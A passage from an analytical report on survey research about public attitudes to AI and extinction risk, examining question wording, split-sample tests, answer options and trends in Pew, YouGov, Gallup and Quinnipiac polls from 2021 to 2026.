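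Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, even though the party had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto. Elsey and Moss suspect that these voters had room to write down AI because they were much less likely to write down climate change. The same explanation would fit the American Republicans in YouGov's August poll.

American results appear to contradict the British comparison. In September 2025, 12% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list, yet in December 24% of the Observatory's respondents named it without a list. The difference is partly because the Observatory asked for three answers. If YouGov's respondents had all used their three choices, and AI had gained in proportion, its share would have been about 18% in September and 23% in August.

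But removing the list should have lowered the figure again, as it did in Britain. The most likely reason it did not is the Observatory's sample, since people who do online studies for pay probably hear more about AI than the average American. The true share of American adults who would have named AI without a list in late 2025 was probably well below 24%, and the 2026 figure of 34% may be too high for the same reason.

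### Why people call AI risky

A survey can also leave the threat open by mentioning AI and letting people say what is wrong with it. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, did this between 9 and 15 June 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew asked these people to give their main reason in their own words and sorted the replies into categories, with some replies fitting more than one.

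| Main reason for rating the risks high | Among those who did so | As a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human skills and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Difficulty of controlling AI | 17% | 10% |
| Crime and other misuse | 11% | 6% |

Pew had the strongest sample of these surveys, a probability sample of 5,023 people with a margin of error of ±1.6 points. Its question was also the least leading, because Pew did not mention extinction or any other particular harm.

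Human survival is not among the four reasons that Kennedy and colleagues single out. Some people who were afraid of extinction may have talked about control instead, so the third row is the result closest to the campaigners' argument. But control covers much more than a superintelligence that escapes its makers. Pew's example is a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", a complaint that many people would make about social media. Fewer than one adult in ten can therefore have given losing control to a superintelligence as the main reason under that heading.

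Asking for the main reason hides secondary worries. A teacher who wrote about children losing their curiosity might also have agreed, if asked, that AI could end humanity. But anyone who seriously expected that would be unlikely to put lazy thinking first. Britons showed similar priorities in 2023, when publicity about extinction was at its height. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 52% thought of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society, and 17% of an apocalypse.

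## Tests of question wording and order

Surveys on AI differ in their samples, dates and earlier questions, so comparing two of them rarely shows the effect of wording. In a split-sample test, the pollster randomly divides one sample and gives each part a different version of a question, so only wording or chance can explain a gap in the answers. Pollsters have seldom done this for advanced AI. YouGov ran an early test in April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask developers for a pause.

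### Three versions of a pause

In its first poll that month, YouGov introduced the pause by quoting the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% were in favour. Citing only the supporters might have pushed people towards yes, so between 7 and 11 April YouGov randomly gave each of a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. One version asked only about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Another quoted the letter, as the first poll had. A balanced version quoted the letter and then its critics, who said it overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits.

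| Version | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Letter quoted | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Letter and critics quoted | 60% | 20% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least for these versions. The results do rule out a dramatic effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, which is too few to rule out a moderate one. For the plain version and the one that quoted the letter, the calculation is:

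- √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) = 0.038, or 3.8 points, the standard error of the difference;
- 1.96 × 3.8 = 7.5 points, the margin of error on the difference.

Observed support was 4 points higher when the letter was quoted, but quoting it could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by 3.

The test had too few respondents to reliably detect a small effect. If quoting the letter truly added 4 points, a test of this size had less than a one-in-five chance of producing a significant result. That chance, called statistical power, was a little under half for a true effect of 7 points and reached 80% only at about 11 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version, or more than 7,000 in all. These figures ignore weighting, which would reduce the test's power further.

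Even the respondents who saw no arguments for a pause had also just spent several minutes answering questions about how humanity might end, with nuclear war, pandemics and hostile AI among the possibilities. This may have reduced the effect of a sentence about "profound risks". A short poll on the pause alone might have shown a larger effect.

Support for the version quoting the letter fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, taken days later (a fall of about three standard errors). YouGov did not stress this change, but it was larger than the gap between different wordings within one poll. YouGov had run the first poll soon after the letter came out, asked fewer questions beforehand, and included adults who weren't citizens, any of which may have contributed to the higher figure.

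Later in April, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the pause in more neutral terms. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and it included the view of technology leaders who disagreed. It found 51% in favour, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who did not know. Rethink Priorities suggests that its framing may explain the lower support. The neutral option could also have drawn people away, but it should have reduced opposition too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 75% for YouGov's balanced version. The remaining gap could come from the wording or from the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited on Prolific and adjusted statistically to match the population.

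### What came before the extinction question

YouGov also changed how it asked about extinction in its second poll, after journalists and social media users commented on the first. In the first poll, YouGov asked people whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then about the pause, with its warning of profound risks, and then how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In the second, it dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause to the end. It first asked about the chance of human extinction in general, then about AI alongside eight other causes. It did not ask the 10% who thought extinction by AI was impossible how concerned they were about it.

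Concern was 46% in both polls. With 1,000 people in the second poll, the combined effect of all the changes was probably no more than about three points in either direction. That range is much narrower than the test of the pause could give, and the result is good evidence that the first poll's warning did not cause most of the concern.

This doesn't show that order is unimportant, because YouGov changed several things at once and some of the effects may have cancelled out. Removing the warning about profound risks probably lowered concern, while asking whether humanity might end within ten years could have raised it. Skipping people who thought extinction was impossible should have made almost no difference, since few of them would have said they were concerned.

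The second poll's answers were also inconsistent. Fewer people were concerned about extinction in general (43%) than about extinction from AI. Since 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine causes, at least that many should have been concerned about extinction in general.

YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A vivid cause makes an event easier to imagine, which people take as a sign that it could happen. The label fits imperfectly, because it isn't a mistake to feel more strongly about a bomb than about an abstraction. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since respondents had been thinking about extinction for several minutes before they were asked about nuclear weapons. YouGov could have separated these explanations by asking half the sample the general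 question last.

Setting a time limit makes a larger difference. Rethink Priorities asked the same respondents about two periods, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within the next 10 years, compared with 22% within the next 50. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, though its answer scale was different, so the 44% is not strictly comparable. Many people apparently see extinction from AI as a danger for later generations.

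### One sentence in several surveys

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several pollsters then asked the public about it. Because the main wording was the same in each poll, comparing the results shows how much other factors can affect them.

| Survey, all in 2023 | Respondents | Agree | Disagree |
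|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June | 2,407 US adults | 59% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 US voters | 70% | – |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, October | Adults in nine countries | 40–56% | 13% or less |

Rethink Priorities also tested whether "agree" and "support" are interchangeable. Each respondent answered in both forms, in random order. Similar shares agreed (59%) and expressed support (58%), but more people disagreed (26%) than opposed (22%). People seem slightly more willing to disagree with a statement than to oppose the policy in it. Some respondents may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so the true difference could be a little larger.

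The 70% comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which reports a YouGov survey from six weeks later. Part of the 11-point gap may reflect who took part. In Rethink Priorities' survey, adults aged 18 to 24 disagreed most, and young people make up a smaller share of voters than of adults. The answer options could explain more. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, which 12% chose. If those people had been required to choose a side and had split like the other respondents, agreement would have been about 67%. The institute's later agree-or-disagree questions offer "not sure" but no neutral option. If it used the same format in 2023, that would leave little of the gap unexplained.

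The polling firm Deltapoll asked a nearly identical question in nine countries, including the United States, for the British government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. American agreement was therefore at most 56%, below both of the earlier American results. But disagreement was also low, at no more than 13% in any country, half the share in Rethink Priorities' survey. At least 31% in every country must have taken neither side, compared with about 15% of Rethink Priorities' respondents. A reader who saw only the agreement figure would conclude that Americans had become less worried since the summer, but the lower disagreement suggests the opposite.

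The wording of the CAIS statement may provoke disagreement for reasons unrelated to AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a new survey in which 31% disagreed with the statement and then explained why. Of these people, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, often ones that the statement names. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Fewer said that AI would not cause extinction (23%) or that it was not a threat yet (22%).

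About 11% of the whole sample rejected the sentence at least partly because of other priorities, and 7% because they did not believe in extinction from AI. Some of the 11% might support strict rules on AI if nobody asked them to rank it with nuclear war. The comparison may also win agreement from people who take it as a sign that experts are serious. Pollsters could measure the net effect by showing half of a sample the sentence without the comparison.

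Surveys with nearly identical wording can also produce very different results if they differ in other ways. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55% were in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities used very similar wording three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Public attention to AI had grown in between, and the samples differed. The 15-point gap in support is nearly four times the gap YouGov found between versions of its question about a pause.

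### Answer options

The answer options can affect results more than the question does. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, carried out on 3 May, probably in 2024, 1,053 people could only answer that progress in AI should be going faster or slower, and 83% chose slower. Earlier in the same survey, 50% had agreed that it would be a good thing if progress was "stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure.

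At least 33% of the sample therefore chose "slower" without agreeing that stopping or significant slowing would be good. The statements differ in strength, and someone who wants a slight slowdown could consistently choose "slower" and not agree with the stronger statement. But people who were happy with the current pace, or who had no opinion, had to choose a side in the forced question, and most of them evidently chose "slower". Since the same people answered both questions, differences between samples can't explain any of the gap.

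The parties also differed less on the forced question. Republicans were 8 points more likely than Democrats to choose "slower" (90% against 82%), but 33 points more likely to agree with stopping or significantly slowing AI (76% against 43%). Majorities may look bipartisan partly because the forced question gave respondents no way to express a weak preference.

Reversing a statement gives a direct check on acquiescence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose". Among Americans surveyed in 2023, 71% agreed with the first statement and 37% with the second. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have agreed with both. Support remains well ahead after any reasonable correction. The study's items on banning smarter-than-human AI and the data centres that could train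 it all begin with "I support", and none has a reversed version, so the same correction isn't possible for a ban.

Asking for a number instead of a verbal label also changes the answers people give about extinction risk. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered verbal options and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and estimated that only 13% would say zero. The most common answer was about 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%, so the public can seem more or less worried depending on which figure is reported. The later question covered a longer period, which accounts for some of the difference between the two surveys. Rethink Priorities warned that many people don't have a clear sense of what the probabilities they give imply.

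### What people take "AI" to mean

People can have different things in mind when they answer the same poll question. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey on 30 October 2025 that asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, such as help with finding information, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered society as well, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

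Second Raven concludes that the frame determined the answer. But it did not assign the frames at random, and people who already dislike AI may be more inclined to think about lost jobs and surveillance. The firm also has an interest in the result, since it argues for the kind of interviews it conducted. The finding is still a reasonable warning about questions on "AI" in general. Definitions such as the one the Future of Life Institute gave its respondents narrow what people might have in mind, but they also add their own slant.

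Rethink Priorities found a possible case of slanted wording in a Monmouth poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 48% in Rethink Priorities' own poll. Rethink Priorities thought the description might bring hostile machines to mind. But its own poll also offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the description. A split-sample test of the description would have measured its effect.

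### Giving both sides before the vote

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a full briefing, while most pollsters give them a sentence or two of argument at most. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, after experts from each side of the debate had checked the material for accuracy and balance. The program's report, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the full questionnaire for a proposal that the government test AI programs before companies can use them for decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment.

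Respondents read a description of the proposal and then rated how convincing they found ten alternating arguments, five for it and five against. They next rated the proposal itself from 0 to 10, and then voted on it. In that final vote, 79% supported the proposal and 20% opposed it.

A majority found each of the ten arguments convincing. The most successful argument against testing, that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests, convinced 69% of respondents, and two of the arguments in favour convinced 84%. At least 53% must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing. Respondents were more likely to find the arguments for testing "very convincing" (33% to 47% for each) than the arguments against (19% to 25%). People can evidently accept that regulation will slow innovation and still want regulation, so majority agreement with an objection does not mean that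 support will collapse.

The questionnaire did not ask respondents about testing before they read the arguments, so it is not known how many changed their minds. According to the University of Maryland, 81% had supported testing in March 2024, but those respondents had also read arguments. They were registered voters, as the programme's March 2024 report states, while the 2025 sample covered all adults. Support for government audits of AI already in use went from 77% to 78%. These figures show that support was stable among people who had read arguments, but not whether it would have been higher or lower among people who had not.

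The format of the final vote raised measured support. On the scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint, 15% chose the midpoint, labelled "just tolerable", and 15% rated it lower. The vote had no middle option, and almost nobody skipped it. About two-thirds of those who chose the midpoint voted in favour, if everyone else voted in line with their rating. Among independents, 52% rated testing above the midpoint and 63% voted for it.

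This effect makes the result easier to compare with a shorter poll. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute gave likely voters one sentence for each side and asked them to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal safety review resembling that for new drugs. In total, 68% chose the review, 20% chose light-touch oversight, and 12% were unsure. Among those who chose, 77% wanted the review, almost the same as the 79% in Maryland's survey, which presented ten arguments. The policies in the two polls weren't identical.

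Maryland's survey is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The testing proposal concerned software that decides who gets a mortgage, and the examples of harm were wrongful fraud accusations and refused insurance claims, which have already happened. The question closest to a ban on a dangerous technology was about an international treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision. Respondents read the strong counterargument that countries which refused to sign or broke the treaty would gain an advantage, and 74% still wanted the United States to work for it. The figure was 81% in 2024, but some of the fall may be because the survey changed from sampling registered voters to sampling all adults. People have decades of experience with weapons treaties and none with superintelligence, so support for banning superintelligence might not hold up as well against a similar argument.

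### Bans, pauses and China in newer polls

The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples in its June 2026 survey and that support for federal oversight "persists" across eight framings. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory safety standards over no regulation. This suggests that voters generally favor oversight, but the range doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the framings also describe different policies. A voter could want mandatory standards without national-security testing, or the reverse.

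The AI Policy Institute's closest thing to a wording test is a pair of questions about a formal review before release. When voters read arguments from both sides and were asked whether they supported the review, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. When the question mentioned new drugs and asked voters to choose between the review and light-touch oversight, 68% chose the review and 20% chose light-touch oversight. The difference between the two results is within the margin of error, as was the difference in YouGov's test of the pause.

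The institute's published results give separate counts for questions that only some voters answered, such as 823 for vote choice, but none for the three pairings of a ban, guardrails and no regulation. This suggests that every voter saw all three pairings. If so, differences between samples do not explain the fall in support for a ban from 63% to 21%. The results also list the winning option second in each pairing. If voters saw that order, it is unlikely to have helped the winners much, because people reading from a screen tend, if anything, to favour the first option.

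The institute's ban was temporary, which made it effectively a pause, but the label before the text was "Ban". Some voters who liked the policy may have disliked the label. AI Impacts, a research group that collected earlier surveys, concluded in 2023 that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Those surveys differed in scope as well as wording. None of these pollsters gave half their respondents "pause" and half "ban" for the same policy. The word "superintelligence" may also affect answers, because it may sound more remote or more sinister than "AI smarter than humans".

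The most common argument against restrictions in these polls is that China could take the lead in AI, and the evidence on whether it reduces support for restrictions is mixed. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development. It also found that the threat of China taking the lead could soften that support, though rapid development remained a minority position. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the country's lead.

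Both results are consistent with concern about China reducing support for regulation, but not enough to reverse the majority in favor. Support for a ban would probably fall more, because safety rules might slow American companies a little, while a ban that China ignored would give China the lead entirely. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify which countries would have to take part. In June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute warned respondents that China might continue without restrictions, 55% still supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, 49% supported them.

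## General unease about AI from 2021 to 2026

Wording affects answers so much that pollsters can reliably detect a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. Several American pollsters do this with questions about AI as a whole. These questions measure general unease about AI, which people may feel because of jobs, misinformation or human relationships, even if they have never thought about extinction. If general unease was already growing, people could have become more worried about extinction, or more willing to accept a ban, without hearing from any campaigner.

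### Pew's question on concern and excitement

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
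| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came before 2025. Concern grew by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and has since stayed within two points of its August 2023 level. During those eight months, ChatGPT became widely known, and the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction both came out. Pew's series cannot separate their effects. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is within the combined margin of error of about 2.4 points.

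The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the question's wording changed once, after the 2021 survey. The 2021 version first explained that AI programs learn tasks "that humans typically do", such as recognising speech, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The 2021 result is therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, but concern differed by only one point between the two versions, and the large rise came later, between two surveys with identical wording. Pew also began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024, and there was no visible jump in concern then either.

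Since 2023, the steady total has hidden opposite movements among younger and older adults.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among people under 30 rose by 16 points in two years, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points in three years. The margin of error is wider for each age group than for the whole sample, but both trends continued over several surveys, so chance is unlikely to explain them. A campaign that reached mainly young people online could therefore seem to have succeeded only because young people were becoming more concerned about AI anyway.

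Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high in June 2025, while only 25% rated its benefits as high. They also found that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. The figures for forming meaningful relationships were 50% and 5%. These answers are consistent with the reasons people gave Pew in their own words, the most common of which was the loss of human skills and connections.

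Americans have not grown fonder of AI as they have used it more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed that question too. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

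### YouGov's rise in early 2025

YouGov asks Americans whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative. Negative answers rose steadily over the first half of 2025 and then stopped rising.

| Survey | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34% | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | – |
| April 2025 | 41% | – |
| June 2025 | 47% | 26% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 32% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 46% | 31% |

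If each poll had a margin of about ±4 points, the 13-point rise from December to June was about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance. Six of the 13 points had come by the first week of March, before *AI 2027* appeared and only a month after ControlAI went public in Britain. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls rose by one point over the same three months, so general unease seems to have started rising first. Unease peaked before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Statement on Superintelligence came out, and it was no higher the following spring.

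Pew found no such rise. Its figure was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Pew asks how people feel and YouGov asks what they expect, so their results could differ without either being wrong. Pew's probability sample is also stronger than YouGov's opt-in one. But the results may also be compatible, because Pew did not ask its question between August and June and would have missed a winter dip in unease followed by a spring recovery. YouGov's 34% may have been the bottom of such a dip or just an unusually low result. In either case, the later rise would look like a bigger change from the past than it was.

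People who used AI regularly were much more positive about it than everyone else. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. Weekly users made up 32% of the public, which implies that about 56% of the rest expected a negative effect. By spring 2026, weekly users had grown to 37% of the public, according to YouGov, but the total share expecting a negative effect had not clearly fallen. New users may have been less enthusiastic than early ones, or one of the two groups may have become more negative.

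YouGov has asked similar questions with different wording, so those results don't belong in the series. On 8–11 August 2025, 45% told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative. Less than a week later, 36% told YouGov that AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. In the later survey, 19% answered "don't know", compared with 6% who answered "not sure" in the earlier one, so people without a firm view probably account for some of the difference. In February and March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects in the past tense, and 43% said they had been negative.

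A change in the answer options had an even larger effect on optimism. YouGov (2026) found 47% negative and 16% positive on 6–9 March 2026, when respondents could say that AI's effects would be "equally" positive and negative. Three weeks later, when the middle option was "neither positive nor negative", the figures were 46% negative and 31% positive. Many mild optimists probably also saw drawbacks and chose "equally" when they could, so the difference between the polls is unlikely to mean that optimism nearly doubled in a month.

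Recent surveys consistently find more negative than positive views of AI among Americans, but the percentages vary. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data and found this balance in all of them. Only 9% were positive in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, where many people chose a middle answer. By contrast, Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody in the middle.

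### Improvement and reversal in Gallup's polls

Some measures of unease about AI fell after 2023. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose ten percentage points to 31%, according to Bentley-Gallup (2025).

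Both trends partly reversed in the survey of May 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% said AI does more harm than good, almost the same as in 2023, and that trust in businesses slipped to 27%, still higher than in 2023. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls followed a similar course to the harm figure, dipping after 2023 and recovering by 2026.

Pew found steady concern in the years when Gallup found improvement, possibly because Gallup asks what AI does, while Pew asks how people feel about its increased use. Someone who had used a chatbot without harm might answer Gallup's question more favorably but be just as concerned when answering Pew's. Much of the shift in Gallup's survey was also to the middle option, "equal amounts," which 57% chose in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

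Opinion again shifted most among adults aged 18 to 29. The share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. These results, from a separate panel asked a different question, support Pew's finding that unease was growing among the young.

### Quinnipiac's questions in 2025 and 2026

Quinnipiac University found a larger change than the other pollsters. It published its first survey on 16 April 2025 and its second on 30 March 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) lists the questions that appeared in both.

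| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

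The 11-point rise on daily life is very unlikely to be chance. Even with 1,000 people in each poll and weights as uneven as YouGov's, the rise would be nearly four standard errors. Part of it came from people making up their minds, since the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who gave an answer, the share expecting more harm still rose from 54% to 62%.

Personal experience doesn't seem to explain the change. Americans used AI more in 2026 (51% had researched a topic with it, up from 37%), but the share who said it affected their day-to-day lives "a lot" was 21% in both surveys. Many probably formed a more negative view of AI from news, conversation or what they expected to happen next.

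All four pollsters found more negative views in 2026 than in 2025, but the size of the increase varied widely.

| Pollster and answer | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June) | 52% (June) | +2 |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | 41% (April) | 46% (March–April) | +5 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% | 39% (May) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April) | 55% (March) | +11 |

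The starting month accounts for some of the variation. If YouGov's comparison began in June 2025, it would show a fall of one point instead of a rise of five, much closer to Pew's result. Quinnipiac's first poll came out in April, before the increase that YouGov found that spring, so some of the 11 points may predate the autumn campaigns. The answer options also matter. Quinnipiac's question had no middle answer, so people who became slightly more negative had to switch sides, while in Pew's question they could stay at "equally concerned and excited".

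### Which worries grew

Worry about jobs grew most. The share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points in under a year in Quinnipiac's polls, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's, and from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026 in Gallup's. Among people under 30, it rose by 12 points in Pew's polls and 13 in Gallup's. The three questions cover different periods (Pew asked about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next ten), so only the direction of change is comparable.

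Workers' fears about jobs, however, fell before rising again. In August 2024, 48% of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. Only 31% said so in June 2025, when negative views of AI's effect on society peaked. By April 2026 the share had risen to 41%. Job fears therefore cannot explain the rise in general unease that YouGov found in early 2025, though they may have contributed to the more negative views in other polls a year later.

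Workers have also been less worried about their own jobs than about the economy. In YouGov's polls, the share concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in April 2026, and it changed little in between. Quinnipiac did find a rise from 21% of workers in 2025, but that was a low point, down from 24% in May 2023.

YouGov's questions about particular dangers show smaller movements, all of them in the spring of 2025.

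| Very concerned about | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Loss of human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

Each five-point rise could be due to chance on its own, and YouGov picked out these worries because they had risen. But they did not fall back afterwards, as chance rises tend to. Worry about very different dangers grew by nearly the same amount, so people seem to have become more negative about AI in general rather than reacted to any one piece of news. However, the share who put little or no trust in AI to give accurate information fell to 45% by April 2026, after rising from 43% to 50% between March and June 2025.

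Of the questions that pollsters repeated, the one about education comes closest to measuring worries about children. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expected AI to do harm in education rose by ten points. Data centres have become a major source of opposition, though there is better evidence of how widespread that opposition is than of how much it has grown. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. A person may object to a data centre because of the electricity and water it uses and have no opinion about superintelligence.

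### High risk without moral opposition

The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, ending six days before the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.6% chose one of the top two answers when asked how risky AI would be for society, and 25.5% did so when asked how beneficial it would be. The second figure is almost the same as Pew's 25% from June. The paper's summary labels the top two answers on risk "very" and "extremely" risky, but its results table labels them "mostly" and "very" risky, so it is unclear how strong a view the 48.6% expressed.

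Only 24.1% of respondents gave one of the top two answers for the risk to themselves, half the share who did so for the risk to society. Large shares chose "somewhat", including 49.5% on the benefits to society, which suggests that many had mixed or weak opinions.

Only a minority opposed creating AI at all. When Eom and colleagues asked whether creating AI was wrong regardless of the potential benefits, about 27% agreed at least somewhat and 49.5% disagreed. At least 22% of the sample must have rated the risk to society highly without agreeing that creating AI was wrong. Similarly, 30% in the Searchlight Institute's poll chose stopping all further progress over having no regulation. The questions are very different, but both results suggest that outright opposition to AI was about half as common as serious unease.

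In this survey, similar shares of Democrats (48.7%), independents (49.5%) and Republicans (47.0%) gave one of the top two answers on AI's risk to society. A partisan gap may have opened since. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Part of this gap could come from differences in the wording of the two questions, but YouGov also found that worry about extinction was rising among liberals and not among conservatives.

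### Other countries

Americans are unusually uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that across 25 countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

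Pew extended its international survey to 37 countries in 2026. The main findings of *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) are pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, and rising concern in some countries but not all. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

South Korea is an exception among richer countries. It had the lowest general concern in Pew's 2025 survey, yet in the British government's nine-country poll of 2023 it had the highest agreement (56%) with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The polls were two years apart and used different samples, but many South Koreans evidently supported guarding against extinction from AI without feeling uneasy about AI in daily life.

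## Experiments that expose people to the extinction argument

Repeated polls can show that opinion has changed, but they rarely show why. Some researchers have therefore given people a talk, an essay or a few headlines about extinction from AI and then asked for their views. These studies estimate how a campaign could affect the people it reaches. Most found that the argument made people slightly more worried, at least for a few minutes.

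Most of the studies measured only beliefs. Campaigners also want people to treat AI as a priority among other problems and to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. Someone can come to think extinction is more likely without doing either.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after the event.

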